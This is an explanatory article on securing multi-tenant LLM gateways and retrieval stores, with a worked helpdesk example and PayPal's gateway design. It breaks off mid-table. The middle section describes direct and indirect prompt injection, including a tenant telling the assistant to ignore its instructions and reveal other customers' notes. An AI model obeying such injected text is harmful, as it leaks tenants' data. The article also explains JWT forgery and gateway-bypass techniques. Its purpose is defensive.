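# Gateway Security for Multi-Tenant LLM Services, and Why the Retrieval Store Needs Its Own Isolation

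## What does an LLM gateway do, and what must it keep apart?

An LLM gateway is a server that sits between software that uses large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind ChatGPT) and the companies or in-house servers that run those models, called providers. Every request passes through the gateway, which checks who sent it, picks a model, applies rate and spending limits, filters content, and forwards it to a provider. The answer comes back through the gateway too.

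Companies install an LLM gateway because direct connections to model providers become unmanageable at some size. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) describes this problem at the payments company PayPal. When each team holds its own vendor key and tracks its own spending, the company has no central place to revoke a key or trace a call to the person who authorized it. By September 2026, PayPal's gateway served more than 12,000 developers and carried about 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day to more than 100 models. In a benchmark against a simulated provider, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds per request.

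"LLM gateway" is a loose term. Kubernetes is an open-source system that many companies use to run software across clusters of machines. Its *Announcing the AI Gateway Working Group* (2026) describes an AI gateway as ordinary network infrastructure with extra policy, rather than a separate type of product. The extra policy includes limits counted in tokens, access control for model APIs, and inspection of the full content of requests and responses.

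An ordinary API gateway can count requests and route them by URL. The cost of an LLM call depends on its tokens, so an LLM gateway has to count those too. It also usually has to read the request body before it can route, because that is where the model's name usually is. Answers stream to the client while the model is still generating them, so the gateway has little chance to inspect a whole answer before the client has part of it. The input is free text, with no fixed format to check it against.

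### Two customers on one service

Suppose a company sells a helpdesk service, and two of its customers, Alder and Birch, both make kitchen appliances. Each has uploaded its manuals, returns policy, old support tickets and internal notes, and its support staff can ask an AI assistant questions. The helpdesk company runs one gateway for both customers, one database for their documents, and one account with a model provider.

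Alder and Birch are tenants, meaning customers (or business units within a large firm) that share infrastructure but whose data and usage must stay separate. The helpdesk company could build a full copy of everything for each tenant. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) points out that the bill would then grow with the number of tenants instead of with actual use, which is why services like this one share infrastructure.

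Alder holds a virtual key, an API key that the gateway issued and maps to Alder's identity, permissions and budget. The gateway holds the upstream credential, the key that the provider accepts. Alder never handles the provider's key, so a leak from Alder's systems cannot expose it. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes the same split for a gateway that connects AI agents to tools. That gateway establishes the client's identity when a request arrives, then swaps it for whatever credential the backend expects.

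Checking Alder's key is authentication, which establishes who is calling. Authorization determines what the caller may do. The *Glossary* in the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025) from NIST, the US standards institute, defines authentication as proving possession and control of something tied to an account, such as a password. It defines authorizing as deciding to grant access, typically by evaluating the person's attributes. NIST wrote these definitions with people in mind, but a gateway key often belongs to a program or a whole company, so a successful check may establish that Alder is calling without identifying the employee.

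Access rules may also need to separate users within a single tenant. Microsoft's *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution* gives the example of a healthcare service where a patient may read only their own record, a finance user only financial data, and a clinical auditor every patient's data.

The assistant can answer questions about Alder's kettles because the service uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up stored documents relevant to a question and puts them in the model's prompt. The service keeps the documents in a retrieval store, usually a vector database. On upload, it cuts each document into passages, called chunks, and uses a separate model to compute an embedding for each one. An embedding is a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. To search, the service computes an embedding of the question and retrieves the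 chunks whose embeddings are closest to it.

### One question from Alder

An Alder support agent types, "How long does a customer have to return a faulty kettle?"

1. The client, Alder's helpdesk software, sends the question along with Alder's virtual key. It has access to those two things only: no documents, and no provider credential.

2. The gateway receives the request and looks up the key. (Some gateways accept a JWT instead, a signed, time-limited statement about the caller.) The encryption on the connection usually ends at the gateway, as *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) notes, so the question and the key are both readable there. The gateway attaches the label "Alder" and passes the request on. No document has entered the picture yet.

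3. The helpdesk application receives the question and the label. Microsoft uses the word orchestrator for this component, the code that decides what to fetch and what to send to the model. The application also holds a login for the retrieval store, and in this service that login can read everything, Birch's chunks included.

4. The application searches the store. It sends the question's embedding and a condition, "only chunks that belong to Alder." The store contains the text, embedding and owner of every chunk from both customers, but about the person asking it has only what the application passes along. If a bug drops the condition, Birch's returns policy is a perfectly good match for a question about returning kettles.

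5. The application assembles the prompt by joining its own instructions, the chunks it got back and the agent's question into one block of text. Ownership labels go missing at this point unless the application copies them in, and even then they are just more words in the prompt.

6. The prompt goes to the model by way of the gateway, which now handles the document text as well as the question. The gateway checks the requested model and the budget, replaces the internal credential with the upstream one, and forwards the request. Which customer it charges depends on the credential the application presents. At PayPal, for example, a business application's credential resolves to the application, not to a person. If the helpdesk application uses one key for all its traffic, the gateway can tell Alder's prompts from Birch's only when the application passes the label along. The provider receives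 the whole prompt and a single credential. On its books the helpdesk company is the only customer.

7. The model generates an answer, the provider streams it back, and the gateway relays it, reads off the token count and writes a usage record. The application hands the answer to the agent's screen.

A gateway may sit only between the application and the provider, in which case the application has to handle customer logins itself. A gateway may also take on more of the work. One proposal in the Kubernetes working group covers integrating RAG systems into the gateway's request processing, and a gateway that works that way handles documents earlier.

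Joining everything into one block of text also allows prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. NIST (2025) traces many of the weaknesses of LLM applications to models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. The injection is direct when the caller sends it, as when a Birch employee tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and print the other customers' notes. It is indirect when it is hidden in content that the service retrieves. For example, a member of the public could send Alder a support ticket containing hidden instructions, the ticket would go into the store, and the model would read it weeks later while answering an Alder agent.

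Birch's direct attempt fails if no Alder chunk is in the prompt, because the model has no Alder text to print. Arceo and Narsing treat the model as untrusted, assume it may leak anything in its context, and conclude that isolation has to happen before prompt assembly. This reasoning is weaker when the model can run its own searches, since search tools often run with the assistant's permissions rather than the user's.

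### Where Alder's data can meet Birch's

There are four such places: the retrieval store, caches, the gateway's own database and logs, and the account with the provider.

The retrieval store is the obvious thing to keep separate for each tenant. The security nonprofit OWASP lists the ten main risks for LLM applications, and its entry *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* includes the case where groups share a vector database and one group's chunks turn up in answers to another's questions. Similarity search does not check permissions, and when Arceo and Narsing searched a shared store with no ownership check, another tenant's data came back in 98 to 100% of their probes. OWASP also warns that attackers can recover a good deal of the source text from embeddings, so storing only the embeddings would not help much. OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list in August. According to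 SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still at the top, and the entry on embeddings now covers customers who infer things about one another's documents even though authentication works.

Caches avoid doing the same work twice. A provider may keep the computation for the opening of a prompt and reuse it when a later prompt begins the same way (a prompt cache), and a gateway may save whole answers. If the gateway saves the answer about Alder's kettles and serves it to a Birch agent who asks the same question, that agent sees Alder's returns policy without searching the retrieval store.

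The gateway also stores keys, budgets, usage logs and sometimes prompts. PayPal's gateway records the caller, model and token count for every request, but the service that computes its metrics does not keep the content it reads. Another operator could choose to log every prompt in full.

Some of these records control where traffic goes, and a customer can do harm through them without reading any data. *Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that keeps a shared record of which model endpoints have recently failed. Two requests from one tenant were enough to push another tenant's traffic onto fallback endpoints, even though the gateway rejected both for exceeding the first tenant's own limit and neither reached a provider. The attacker needed the endpoints' internal identifiers, which the experimenters supplied, and how easily a real customer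 could find them is unmeasured. No documents leaked, but a fallback endpoint may be in a region where the victim has promised not to send data.

The provider account is the easiest to overlook, because neither customer ever touches it. If the gateway sends both customers' requests through one upstream credential (key pooling), they share one quota and one bill. In another of Gao and colleagues' tests, a tenant that stayed within its own allowance still used up the capacity it shared with a second tenant, and the gateway then sent the second tenant's requests elsewhere. With a pooled key, the provider also does not separate Alder from Birch in anything else it divides only by account.

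### Who might attack

The most likely attacker may be a legitimate customer. A Birch user with a valid key can pass every authentication check and ask questions designed to bring up Alder's documents. Arceo and Narsing list this malicious tenant among the adversaries they defend against, and the attacker in Gao and colleagues' tests is also an ordinary tenant with a valid key. Birch can also upload a document with hidden instructions, which can end up in Alder's prompt if the ownership condition fails during an Alder search. The same missing check can therefore allow both data leaks and prompt injection.

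The gateway cannot distinguish an outsider using Alder's stolen key from Alder. The thief can send any request Alder is allowed to send and spend Alder's budget until someone notices. Good isolation protects Birch from the thief but does not protect Alder. A thief who steals the upstream credential can call the provider directly, bypassing all of the gateway's limits and filters.

An attacker could also take over the gateway itself. Sasidharan and colleagues call their own gateway "a high-value target" because it brokers credentials for every provider. Someone who controls it can read both customers' prompts and answers, including retrieved documents, and can attach any tenant label to a request. Arceo and Narsing exclude compromised server processes, insiders with infrastructure access, and cache-timing attacks from their threat model. Their architecture can stop Birch from reading Alder's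 documents through search and still offer no protection once somebody has taken over the server that enforces the rules.

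## How does the gateway know who is calling?

The gateway identifies the caller only by the credential the client presents, usually a virtual key or a JWT. The upstream credential can't identify the caller because it is the same for requests from Alder and Birch.

If the helpdesk company gave Alder the provider's key instead of a client credential, the key could leak, as keys in client software tend to do. Researchers at Stanford and UC Davis scanned roughly 10 million web pages and found 1,748 working credentials, including OpenAI keys, as Totten (2026) recounts in *Stanford Found 1,748 API Keys on the Open Web*. The average credential had been public for 12 months. Most were in JavaScript files, often because a build tool had copied a secret setting into code that every visitor's browser downloads. The cloud security firm Wiz checked 50 AI companies and found that 65% had leaked verified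 secrets on GitHub, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* (2025).

When a virtual key leaks, the helpdesk company cancels one record in its gateway without Birch noticing, but it has to replace a leaked provider key for every tenant at once.

The provider also decides what its own keys can do, and can change this after a company has handed them out. For years Google described some of its API keys as safe to put in public code because they only identified a project for billing. When a developer switched on the API for Google's Gemini models, every existing key in the same project gained access to it. *3,000 Google API Keys Just Got a Lot More Dangerous* (Totten, 2026) reports that Truffle Security found 2,863 such keys live on the open internet. One developer, who normally paid about $180 a month, reported a bill of $82,314 for two days in February. The gateway's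 own record determines what a virtual key can do, so the operator controls its access, although a key allowed to use "all models" gains access to each model the operator adds.

### Virtual keys

To issue a virtual key, the gateway generates a long random string and shows it once to Alder's administrator. It stores a hash instead of the string itself. The hash is a fixed-length fingerprint that is easy to compute from the key and infeasible to reverse. Alongside the hash, the gateway records the key's owner, the models the key may call, its budget, and perhaps an expiry date. When a request arrives, the gateway hashes the key in the request and finds the matching row, which identifies Alder as the caller and lists what Alder may do. To revoke the key, an administrator deletes the row or marks it as revoked.

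Someone who copies the table of hashes gets nothing they can present to the gateway, because the keys are random. People choose guessable passwords, so password databases need deliberately slow hash functions, but nobody can guess a random 128-bit key even if the hash function is fast. A short key that an administrator typed in by hand doesn't have this protection.

The hash also protects only the copy of the key in the table. Aikido (2026) reported that when a caller used an expired virtual key, LiteLLM versions up to 1.80.14 printed the full key in the error message. Anyone who could read the logs could collect those keys and wait for an administrator to reactivate one.

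The lookup must also run before the gateway knows anything about the caller. In some LiteLLM versions, the query included the caller's text directly, so someone without a key could use it to read the gateway's database (Rapid7, 2026).

### JSON Web Tokens

A JWT contains information about the caller, whereas a virtual key is meaningless without the gateway's table. When an Alder agent logs in, a login service (the issuer) writes a short block of data about the agent, signs it with a private key, and gives the result to the agent's software. The issuer publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the data came from the issuer and that nobody has altered it since.

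Here is a token for an Alder agent, without its signature:

```
Header:  { "alg": "ES256", "kid": "key-7" }

Claims:  { "iss": "helpdesk-login",
           "sub": "agent-417",
           "aud": "helpdesk-gateway",
           "exp": 1796119500,
           "tenant": "alder" }
```

The header names the signature algorithm and the issuer's key. Each field in the second block is a claim. `iss` is the issuer, `sub` (subject) is the person, `aud` (audience) is the intended recipient, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:05 UTC on December 1, 2026. The JWT standard defines those four names, and the helpdesk company added `tenant`. Anyone who holds the token can read the claims, but changing them invalidates the signature.

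The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, publishes its advice on checking these tokens in RFC 8725, *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2020). A draft replacement with the same title (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026) covers attacks that became known after 2020.

Suppose the token arrives at 10:02. The gateway goes through six checks.

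1. **Algorithm.** The gateway has its own list of permitted algorithms, with only ES256 on it, and the token's header matches. The list has to be the gateway's own because the sender writes the header. An attacker can set the algorithm to "none", and some libraries have then accepted the token without checking any signature. Other software banned "none" by name and let "noNE" through, which is why the draft recommends a list of permitted values instead of a list of banned ones.

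A subtler attack swaps one real algorithm for another. RS256 signs with a private key and verifies with the public one, while HS256 uses a single secret for both. The attacker downloads the issuer's public key, uses it as an HS256 secret to sign a forged token, and labels the token HS256. A library that chooses the algorithm from the label then runs HS256 with the issuer's public key and accepts the signature. To prevent this, the draft requires that each key be used with exactly one algorithm.

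2. **Signature.** The gateway finds `key-7` among the issuer's published keys and verifies the signature. It should get those keys from an address in its own configuration, since an address inside the token would let an attacker supply the key. If Birch took a token of its own and changed "birch" to "alder", the signature would no longer match. Some libraries have also confused a successful decryption with a valid signature. Those are different things, because anyone can encrypt a message to a public key.

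3. **Issuer.** The value `helpdesk-login` is an issuer the gateway accepts, and `key-7` belongs to it. With a single login service this looks like a formality. It matters much more when tenants bring their own login systems. Birch's system could then sign a token that contains `"tenant": "alder"`, and the signature would be perfectly genuine. The gateway needs a rule that tokens from Birch's issuer can only ever mean Birch. (A gateway with several issuers has to read `iss` before checking the signature, to know which keys to use, and it should do nothing else with the value until the signature passes.)

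4. **Audience.** The token names `helpdesk-gateway`, which is this gateway.

5. **Expiry.** It is 10:02 and the token lasts until 10:05. Gateways often allow a minute or so for clocks that disagree.

6. **Tenant.** The gateway looks up "alder", finds an active customer, and attaches that tenant to the request. If the claim is missing, the gateway should refuse the request instead of falling back on a default tenant. The draft also warns that attackers can use claims to inject commands when software puts them into database lookups, so the gateway should treat even a signed claim as plain data.

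The helpdesk company also runs a reports site where customers look at their ticket statistics. The same agent logs in there and gets a second token from the same login service, identical except that its audience is `helpdesk-reports`. Here is what happens if both tokens reach the gateway at 10:02:

| Check | Token for the gateway | Token for the reports site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm | passes | passes |
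| Signature | passes | passes |
| Issuer | passes | passes |
| Audience | passes | **fails**: names `helpdesk-reports` |
| Expiry | passes | not reached |
| Tenant | passes | not reached |

The second token is genuine and belongs to an Alder agent. Every customer who logs in to the reports site gives it a valid token. Without the gateway's audience check, an outside contractor running the site, or an attacker who had broken into it, could send those tokens to the gateway and ask questions as any of those customers. Sheffer and colleagues call this a substitution attack.

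The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, requires this check in its authorization rules. An MCP server must reject any token whose audience is another service. It also may not forward the client's token to the service behind it and must obtain a separate token for that call. An LLM gateway keeps client and provider credentials separate in the same way.

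Many gateways accept both keys and tokens. For these gateways, NIST's guidelines for protecting APIs, SP 800-228, recommend converting each credential into one internal form before applying any policy. Later checks then receive a value such as "Alder, agent 417" or "Alder, no named person", and do not need separate rules for each type of credential.

### What happens when a key or token has to stop working

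| | Virtual key | JWT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When revocation takes effect | At the next lookup, or when cached copies expire | When the token expires, unless the gateway also keeps a list of cancelled tokens |
| What the gateway needs to check it | The key table, or a cached row from it | The issuer's public keys, which rarely change |
| What a thief gets from one stolen credential | The key's full permissions until someone revokes it | One user's access to one audience until expiry |
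| What a thief gets from the issuing side | Hashes, which the gateway will not accept | With the signing key, valid tokens for any user of any tenant |

In principle, virtual keys have the advantage on revocation, but only if somebody revokes them. On May 27, 2026, the LiteLLM project mistakenly published to a public repository a configuration file containing the master key to one of its experimental platforms. The team flagged the exposed keys for revocation but never revoked that one, and an attacker used it on October 10, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), which draws on the project's own analysis. A credential with a five-minute lifetime would have expired long before the attack without anyone revoking it.

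Short-lived tokens have drawbacks too. If Alder's tokens last five minutes, the agents' software has to fetch a new one every five minutes, and an outage at the login service locks everyone out within five minutes. Longer-lived tokens can keep working through an outage, but a stolen one also works for longer. The gateway can reject stolen tokens by checking a list of cancelled ones, but it must then go back to looking something up on every request.

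Long connections complicate both options. PayPal's gateway carries voice calls of up to 30 minutes over a single connection. If a gateway checked credentials only when a connection opened, a caller whose credentials were revoked mid-call would stay connected until the call ended.

The operator also has to decide what the gateway does when it cannot reach its key table. It can refuse all requests (fail closed) or let them through unchecked. PayPal's gateway refuses requests when the service that authenticates them is down. Caching keeps most lookups away from the database, but it also makes benchmark results look better. All the simulated users in PayPal's test shared one credential, so the gateway answered from memory, and the 4-millisecond median leaves out the time a fresh lookup takes.

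JWTs look worst in the last row of the table. If the issuer signs with HS256 and a weak secret, such as a memorable password, an attacker does not need to break into the login service. One captured token is enough, because the attacker can try secrets offline until one reproduces the signature.

A stolen virtual key can also give an attacker more access than its record indicates. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three flaws that together let a default low-privilege user become an administrator. The attacks on LiteLLM in STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) also start from an ordinary internal user's key.

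### Credentials that a thief cannot use

Virtual keys and ordinary JWTs are bearer credentials, so the gateway accepts them from anyone who presents them. Alternatively, the gateway can require callers to prove they hold a private key that never leaves their machine.

In ordinary HTTPS only the server proves its identity. With mutual TLS the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. Under the IETF standard RFC 8705, the token issuer puts a hash of the client's certificate inside the token, and the gateway compares it with the certificate on the connection. Somebody who copies Alder's token out of a log can't use it without Alder's private key. If a load balancer in front of the gateway ends the encrypted connection, it must pass the client's certificate to the gateway in a header and remove any such header that an outsider sends.

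RFC 9449 describes DPoP, a method that does not depend on the connection. The client creates its own key pair, and the issuer puts a hash of the public key in the token. With every request, the client signs a small proof that contains the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The proof does not cover the request body, so someone who intercepted a token and a fresh proof could send them to the same address with a different question, unless the gateway keeps track of the unique numbers it has already seen.

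RFC 9700, the IETF's current security advice for OAuth (the family of standards for issuing access tokens), recommends binding tokens to their holders with methods like these. Neither method helps if the attacker controls the client machine, because the attacker can then sign with the machine's key.

The helpdesk application is a program, so it can't log in the way a person does. Programs traditionally identify themselves with a stored password or key, which somebody can leak. Workload identity removes the stored secret. The cloud platform or cluster that started the program can already identify it, so it can issue the program a short-lived credential on request. A gateway can use workload identity both to recognize the applications that call it and to identify itself to a cloud provider that hosts models.

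### How PayPal does it

PayPal's gateway accepts three kinds of credential, none of which is a vendor's key. Developers use personal access tokens tied to their corporate identities, and business applications use credentials tied to their registrations. The third kind, a short-lived JWT, is for platforms that act for other people, such as an internal tool that runs AI agents for its users. If such a platform used its own application credential, the gateway could identify the platform but not the person using it, so PayPal built what Sasidharan and colleagues call a mint service to issue the JWTs.

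A user signs in to the platform through the company's single sign-on system, which issues an identity token that records which platform the user signed in to. The platform sends the token to the mint service, which verifies it and checks that the platform is registered and active. The mint service issues a new JWT identifying the user and the platform. The gateway verifies that JWT with published keys, without calling the mint service.

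The platform needs no secret of its own to get a token, so it has none to leak. It also cannot choose which user a token is for, so an attacker who took over the platform could not obtain one for an executive who had never signed in there. The attacker could presumably still misuse the sign-ins of people who do use the platform, but not for long, because each token expires no later than the identity token used to obtain it.

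Platforms may add labels to a token, such as the name of a workflow. Labels never widen what the holder may call or spend, and the mint service rejects any label it does not recognize. In the helpdesk case, the application could attach the label "tenant: alder" for the monthly bill, but the label would not give access to anything that belongs to Alder, because the tenant used for access would have to come from the verified identity. A minted token can also carry a signed spending cap for a whole workflow, which applies on top of each user's own budget and can only restrict spending further.

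The gateway picks a credential for each provider request. Depending on the provider, this may be a credential it brokers for the individual user, its own workload identity, or a short-lived credential limited to the calling application. It fetches secrets from a managed store at runtime, so its code and static configuration contain no secret values. It issues a vendor credential only after confirming that the caller may use the model.

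All of PayPal's callers are its own staff and software, behind a single corporate login. The helpdesk company could not copy the mint service unchanged, because Alder and Birch may each have their own login system. It would have to accept identity tokens from both and apply the issuer check above, so that a token from Birch's system can only identify a Birch user.

### Gateways that let anyone in

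Many deployed gateways do much less. LiteLLM has a master key, which is the administrator's credential, and the project's setup guide uses `sk-1234` as the example. In February 2026, Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM servers that were reachable from the internet. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that 9.6% of them accepted that key or required no authentication. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026), 191 of these 294 servers had no key set and would have accepted anything, and the other 103 still used the key from the guide.

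The master key is the administrator's credential, and setting it also turns authentication on. Before version 1.82.0-stable, a server without a master key gave every caller full administrator rights. Administrators can read the provider keys that the server stores, so an anonymous visitor to such a server could get those keys too.

It is unclear how common this is now. Wiz scanned again in August and found more than 85,000 instances, but most appeared to be test systems or honeypots (decoy servers that record attacks), so that count can't be compared with February's, which may also include some test systems. Attackers are certainly looking for gateways they can get into. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that attackers logged in to the company's honeypots with `sk-1234` and asked the model to name itself, apparently to learn which provider's account they had reached.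 Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports about 3,900 requests from 73 addresses to LiteLLM's administrator routes, some with no key and others with guesses such as `sk-admin`.

LiteLLM's security policy treats a missing master key as a setup mistake, not a vulnerability. Its guide tells operators to replace the example key with a long random value, but in September the example was still `sk-1234`. The mistake is the operator's, but the software could catch it by refusing to start when the master key is missing or well known, as PayPal's gateway does when its model registry or policy is invalid.

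Setting a strong key did not fully solve the problem either. LiteLLM's endpoint for MCP tools accepted both LiteLLM's own keys and tokens for outside services such as GitHub in the same header, and it forwarded the outside tokens. When a credential failed the check for a LiteLLM key, the code assumed it was an outside token and continued with an empty identity that had no restrictions. Shriki found that the single letter "a" was enough to open a session, and confirmed that the flaw was exploitable on hundreds of internet-facing servers. LiteLLM has since fixed it, but attackers have used it against Wiz's honeypots. Following the MCP rule against forwarding a client's token would have ruled out the design that led to the bug. The gateway also should have refused the request when the credential failed the check.

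## How does it tie each request to a tenant, a model and a budget?

After the gateway verifies a credential, it has to determine which tenant the request belongs to, which model may answer it, and which budget to charge. The client may ask for a model by name, but the gateway must get the tenant from the credential and use the tenant to find the budget.

Suppose Alder pays extra for its own copy of a model in a European data center, which the gateway's settings call `alder-eu`. Birch uses `shared-us`, a copy it shares with other customers. The helpdesk software puts the customer's name in a header, a labelled line sent ahead of the body of a web request, and an engineer writes the obvious rule:

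```
WRONG
tenant = value of the X-Tenant header
send the request to that tenant's deployment
```

This rule passes every test because the company's own software always fills in the header correctly. But anyone with a valid key can write their own request. If a Birch user sends a valid Birch key with `X-Tenant: alder`, the gateway accepts the key and runs the request on Alder's deployment, at Alder's expense. If the helpdesk application uses the same header to search the store, the Birch user gets Alder's documents too.

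```
RIGHT
tenant = owner recorded for the verified credential
delete any X-Tenant header the client sent
write a new X-Tenant header containing tenant
if tenant may not use the requested model, refuse
send the request to the deployment for that tenant and model
```

A request can carry the same header twice, so if the gateway added its own copy without deleting the client's, software further along might read the client's.

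Moving the tenant's name into the request body, URL or hostname does not help, because the client writes all of those. The gateway can compare a name in the URL with the credential and refuse the request if they disagree. Some people serve several tenants, such as the helpdesk company's own support staff. Their credential can list both Alder and Birch, and a header can then choose between the two but cannot add a third.

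The same problem arises if the helpdesk application sends every customer's prompts through the gateway with one key, because the gateway then has to rely on the application to identify the tenant. tianpan.co's *Multi-Tenant LLM API Infrastructure*, a practitioner's guide, recommends giving each customer of such a service its own virtual key from the start. The application would then use Alder's key for Alder's prompts. A bug could still make it pick the wrong key, but Alder's limits would apply to any request sent with Alder's key, whatever the request contained.

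### PayPal's gateway, step by step

PayPal built its gateway on Envoy, an open-source proxy, and split the work between two programs. A separate control service handles whatever needs a lookup elsewhere, such as who the caller is and how much they have spent. A small filter inside Envoy processes the text, because one streamed answer can arrive in thousands of pieces and Sasidharan and colleagues did not want a network round trip for each.

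1. **Buffer the body.** Envoy holds the request until it has the whole body, up to a size limit, because the model's name is in there. The URL path has already identified the API format the client uses.

2. **Authenticate the caller.** The control service checks the token or application credential, as the previous section describes.

3. **Resolve the model.** It looks up the requested name in a registry, a validated list of models, the providers that serve them, and prices. Several names can point to one model, and the access rules use the model's permanent identifier, so a caller can't get around a ban by using an alias.

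4. **Check access.** Platform administrators set the outer limits and business units can narrow them, for instance by switching a model off for their own staff. Some rules name a leader, and they cover anyone whose reporting chain includes that leader. When a team moves to another part of the company, its access changes without anyone editing a rule.

5. **Obtain the upstream credential.** The control service does this only once the access check has passed.

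6. **Check rate and spend.** The control service compares the caller's recorded spending with every budget that covers this model.

7. **Rewrite the route.** The control service changes the URL path to the one the provider expects and tells Envoy to discard its earlier choice of route. Envoy can choose a route as soon as the headers arrive, which is before anything has read the model's name or checked the caller.

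8. **Translate.** The filter converts the request into the provider's format.

9. **Meter the stream.** As the answer comes back, the filter converts each piece into the client's format and picks out the token counts. When the stream ends, the control service prices the request and records the spending. If the provider rejected the upstream credential, the control service also drops its cached copy.

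Some applications add a check for sensitive data before the prompt leaves the company, which is a matter for the next section.

A caller who asks for a model they may not use gets the same 404 error, "model not found or not available", as a caller who asks for a model that doesn't exist. The server logs the real reason. If the helpdesk company's gateway answered "you may not use `alder-warranty-model`", a Birch user could guess model names and find out that Alder had commissioned a model for warranty claims.

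PayPal also decided in advance what happens to requests when each part breaks:

| Failure | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| The control service is down | The gateway rejects the request |
| The access check hits an error | The gateway denies access |
| The spending check hits an error | The gateway denies the request if it is enforcing budgets, and only logs the error if it is running them in trial mode |
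| The data-protection check can't finish | The request never leaves the gateway |
| The registry or policy is invalid at startup | The gateway refuses to start |
| A policy update fails to load | The last good version stays in force |
| The metrics service is down | Traffic carries on as normal |
| The client disconnects mid-answer | The gateway still writes a usage record |

Access and data protection fail closed, and monitoring fails open. Keeping the last good policy when an update fails is a compromise between the two. It avoids an outage, but a person whose access an administrator has just removed keeps that access until an update loads. PayPal's management API shows the saved and enforced versions separately, so an administrator can at least see when they differ.

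The last row of the table comes from a mistake in an early version of the gateway, which sent usage events through an in-memory queue and silently lost some of them, including when a client disconnected before the final token counts arrived. PayPal moved the record to Envoy's access log, which Envoy writes for every request, even an interrupted one. The gateway also generates the ID it uses to remove duplicate records, because a client that could choose the ID could reuse it and keep its later requests off the bill.

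### How much traffic, and how much delay

By September 2026 the gateway was handling millions of requests a day, and its busiest workload had reached 60,000 requests a minute. It could also carry more than 2,000 voice calls at once.

The 4-millisecond median delay comes from a test against a synthetic provider that always took 110 milliseconds to respond. Sasidharan and colleagues ran two copies of the gateway at roughly 1,100 requests a second, then four copies at roughly 2,300, for five minutes each. The 99th-percentile delay was 10 or 11 milliseconds, so one request in a hundred was delayed longer, and no request failed. Doubling both the load and the number of copies barely changed the figures.

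The top rate tested is more than twice that of PayPal's busiest workload, but nobody tested the gateway near its breaking point. Timing stopped when the provider began to answer, so the result excludes translating and metering the answer. It also covers only the core steps, and optional policies would add time.

PayPal's tenants are also business units of one company, so an employee who abuses another unit's budget answers to a manager and is bound by a contract. Alder and Birch are competitors, and either could have a dishonest user whom the helpdesk company has never met. PayPal's experience is good evidence that these checks can run at scale without slowing people down, but much weaker evidence of how well they withstand a hostile customer.

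### Dedicated, shared and mixed deployments

A deployment is a running copy of a model that the gateway can send requests to. The helpdesk company can give each tenant its own deployment, have all tenants share one, or give some tenants their own and have the rest share.

| | Cost | Isolation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Dedicated:** one deployment per tenant | Highest, because someone pays for the idle hours | Other tenants can't use up the capacity, and the operator can fix the region |
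| **Shared:** one deployment for all tenants | Lowest, because busy and quiet tenants balance out | Depends on the gateway's limits, and on how the model server handles its cache |
| **Mixed:** dedicated for some tenants, shared for the rest | In between | Strong for tenants with their own deployment, provided their traffic never spills into the shared one |

If Alder's agents work ten hours a day, five days a week, a dedicated deployment sits idle for 118 of the week's 168 hours. Cunningham (2026), in *Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms*, describes this as capacity stranded on idle models. Cunningham also criticizes plain rate limits on shared deployments because they ignore how much requests vary in the resources they use. Cunningham instead proposes giving each workload an explicit entitlement to part of the capacity and letting low-priority work use whatever is left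 over. In a test on overloaded servers, this kept response times bounded for workloads with guarantees by throttling low-priority traffic. Without this control, response times kept getting worse for all workloads.

In a mixed setup, the fallback rule needs particular care. When `alder-eu` is full, the gateway could send the overflow to `shared-us` without Alder's staff noticing. If Alder bought the European deployment because it had promised to keep its data in Europe, that would break the promise, so the gateway should refuse the request instead. Gao and colleagues showed that another tenant can deliberately trigger this kind of rerouting. PayPal's gateway limits automatic fallback to a single retry, and only when the connection fails or the provider reports that the service is unavailable.

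A dedicated deployment also does nothing to keep Birch's documents out of Alder's prompts. That depends on the search that ran earlier.

### Limits counted in tokens

Because the cost of a call depends on its tokens, providers limit tokens as well as requests. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists Anthropic's per-minute limits for its lowest tier of customers as 50 requests, 30,000 to 500,000 input tokens and 8,000 to 80,000 output tokens, depending on the model. A gateway that serves many tenants from one account has to divide limits like these among them.

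The usual method is the token bucket. (The name is older than language models, but here each token in the bucket pays for one token of text.) Each tenant has a bucket with a maximum size, which refills at a steady rate. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) describes the calculation at each request:

available = min(capacity, stored + refill rate × seconds since the last refill)

If the request costs no more than what is available, the gateway subtracts the cost and lets it through. Otherwise it refuses.

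Suppose Alder has a bucket of 100,000 tokens that refills at 100,000 a minute, or about 1,667 a second. Alder's software sends a batch of requests at once, each with 8,000 tokens of input and a maximum answer length of 4,000 tokens. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so the gateway reserves the worst case, 12,000 tokens per request.

| Request | Available before | Reserved | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
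| 1st | 100,000 | 12,000 | 88,000 |
| 2nd | 88,000 | 12,000 | 76,000 |
| ... | | | |
| 8th | 16,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| 9th | 4,000 | refused | 4,000 |

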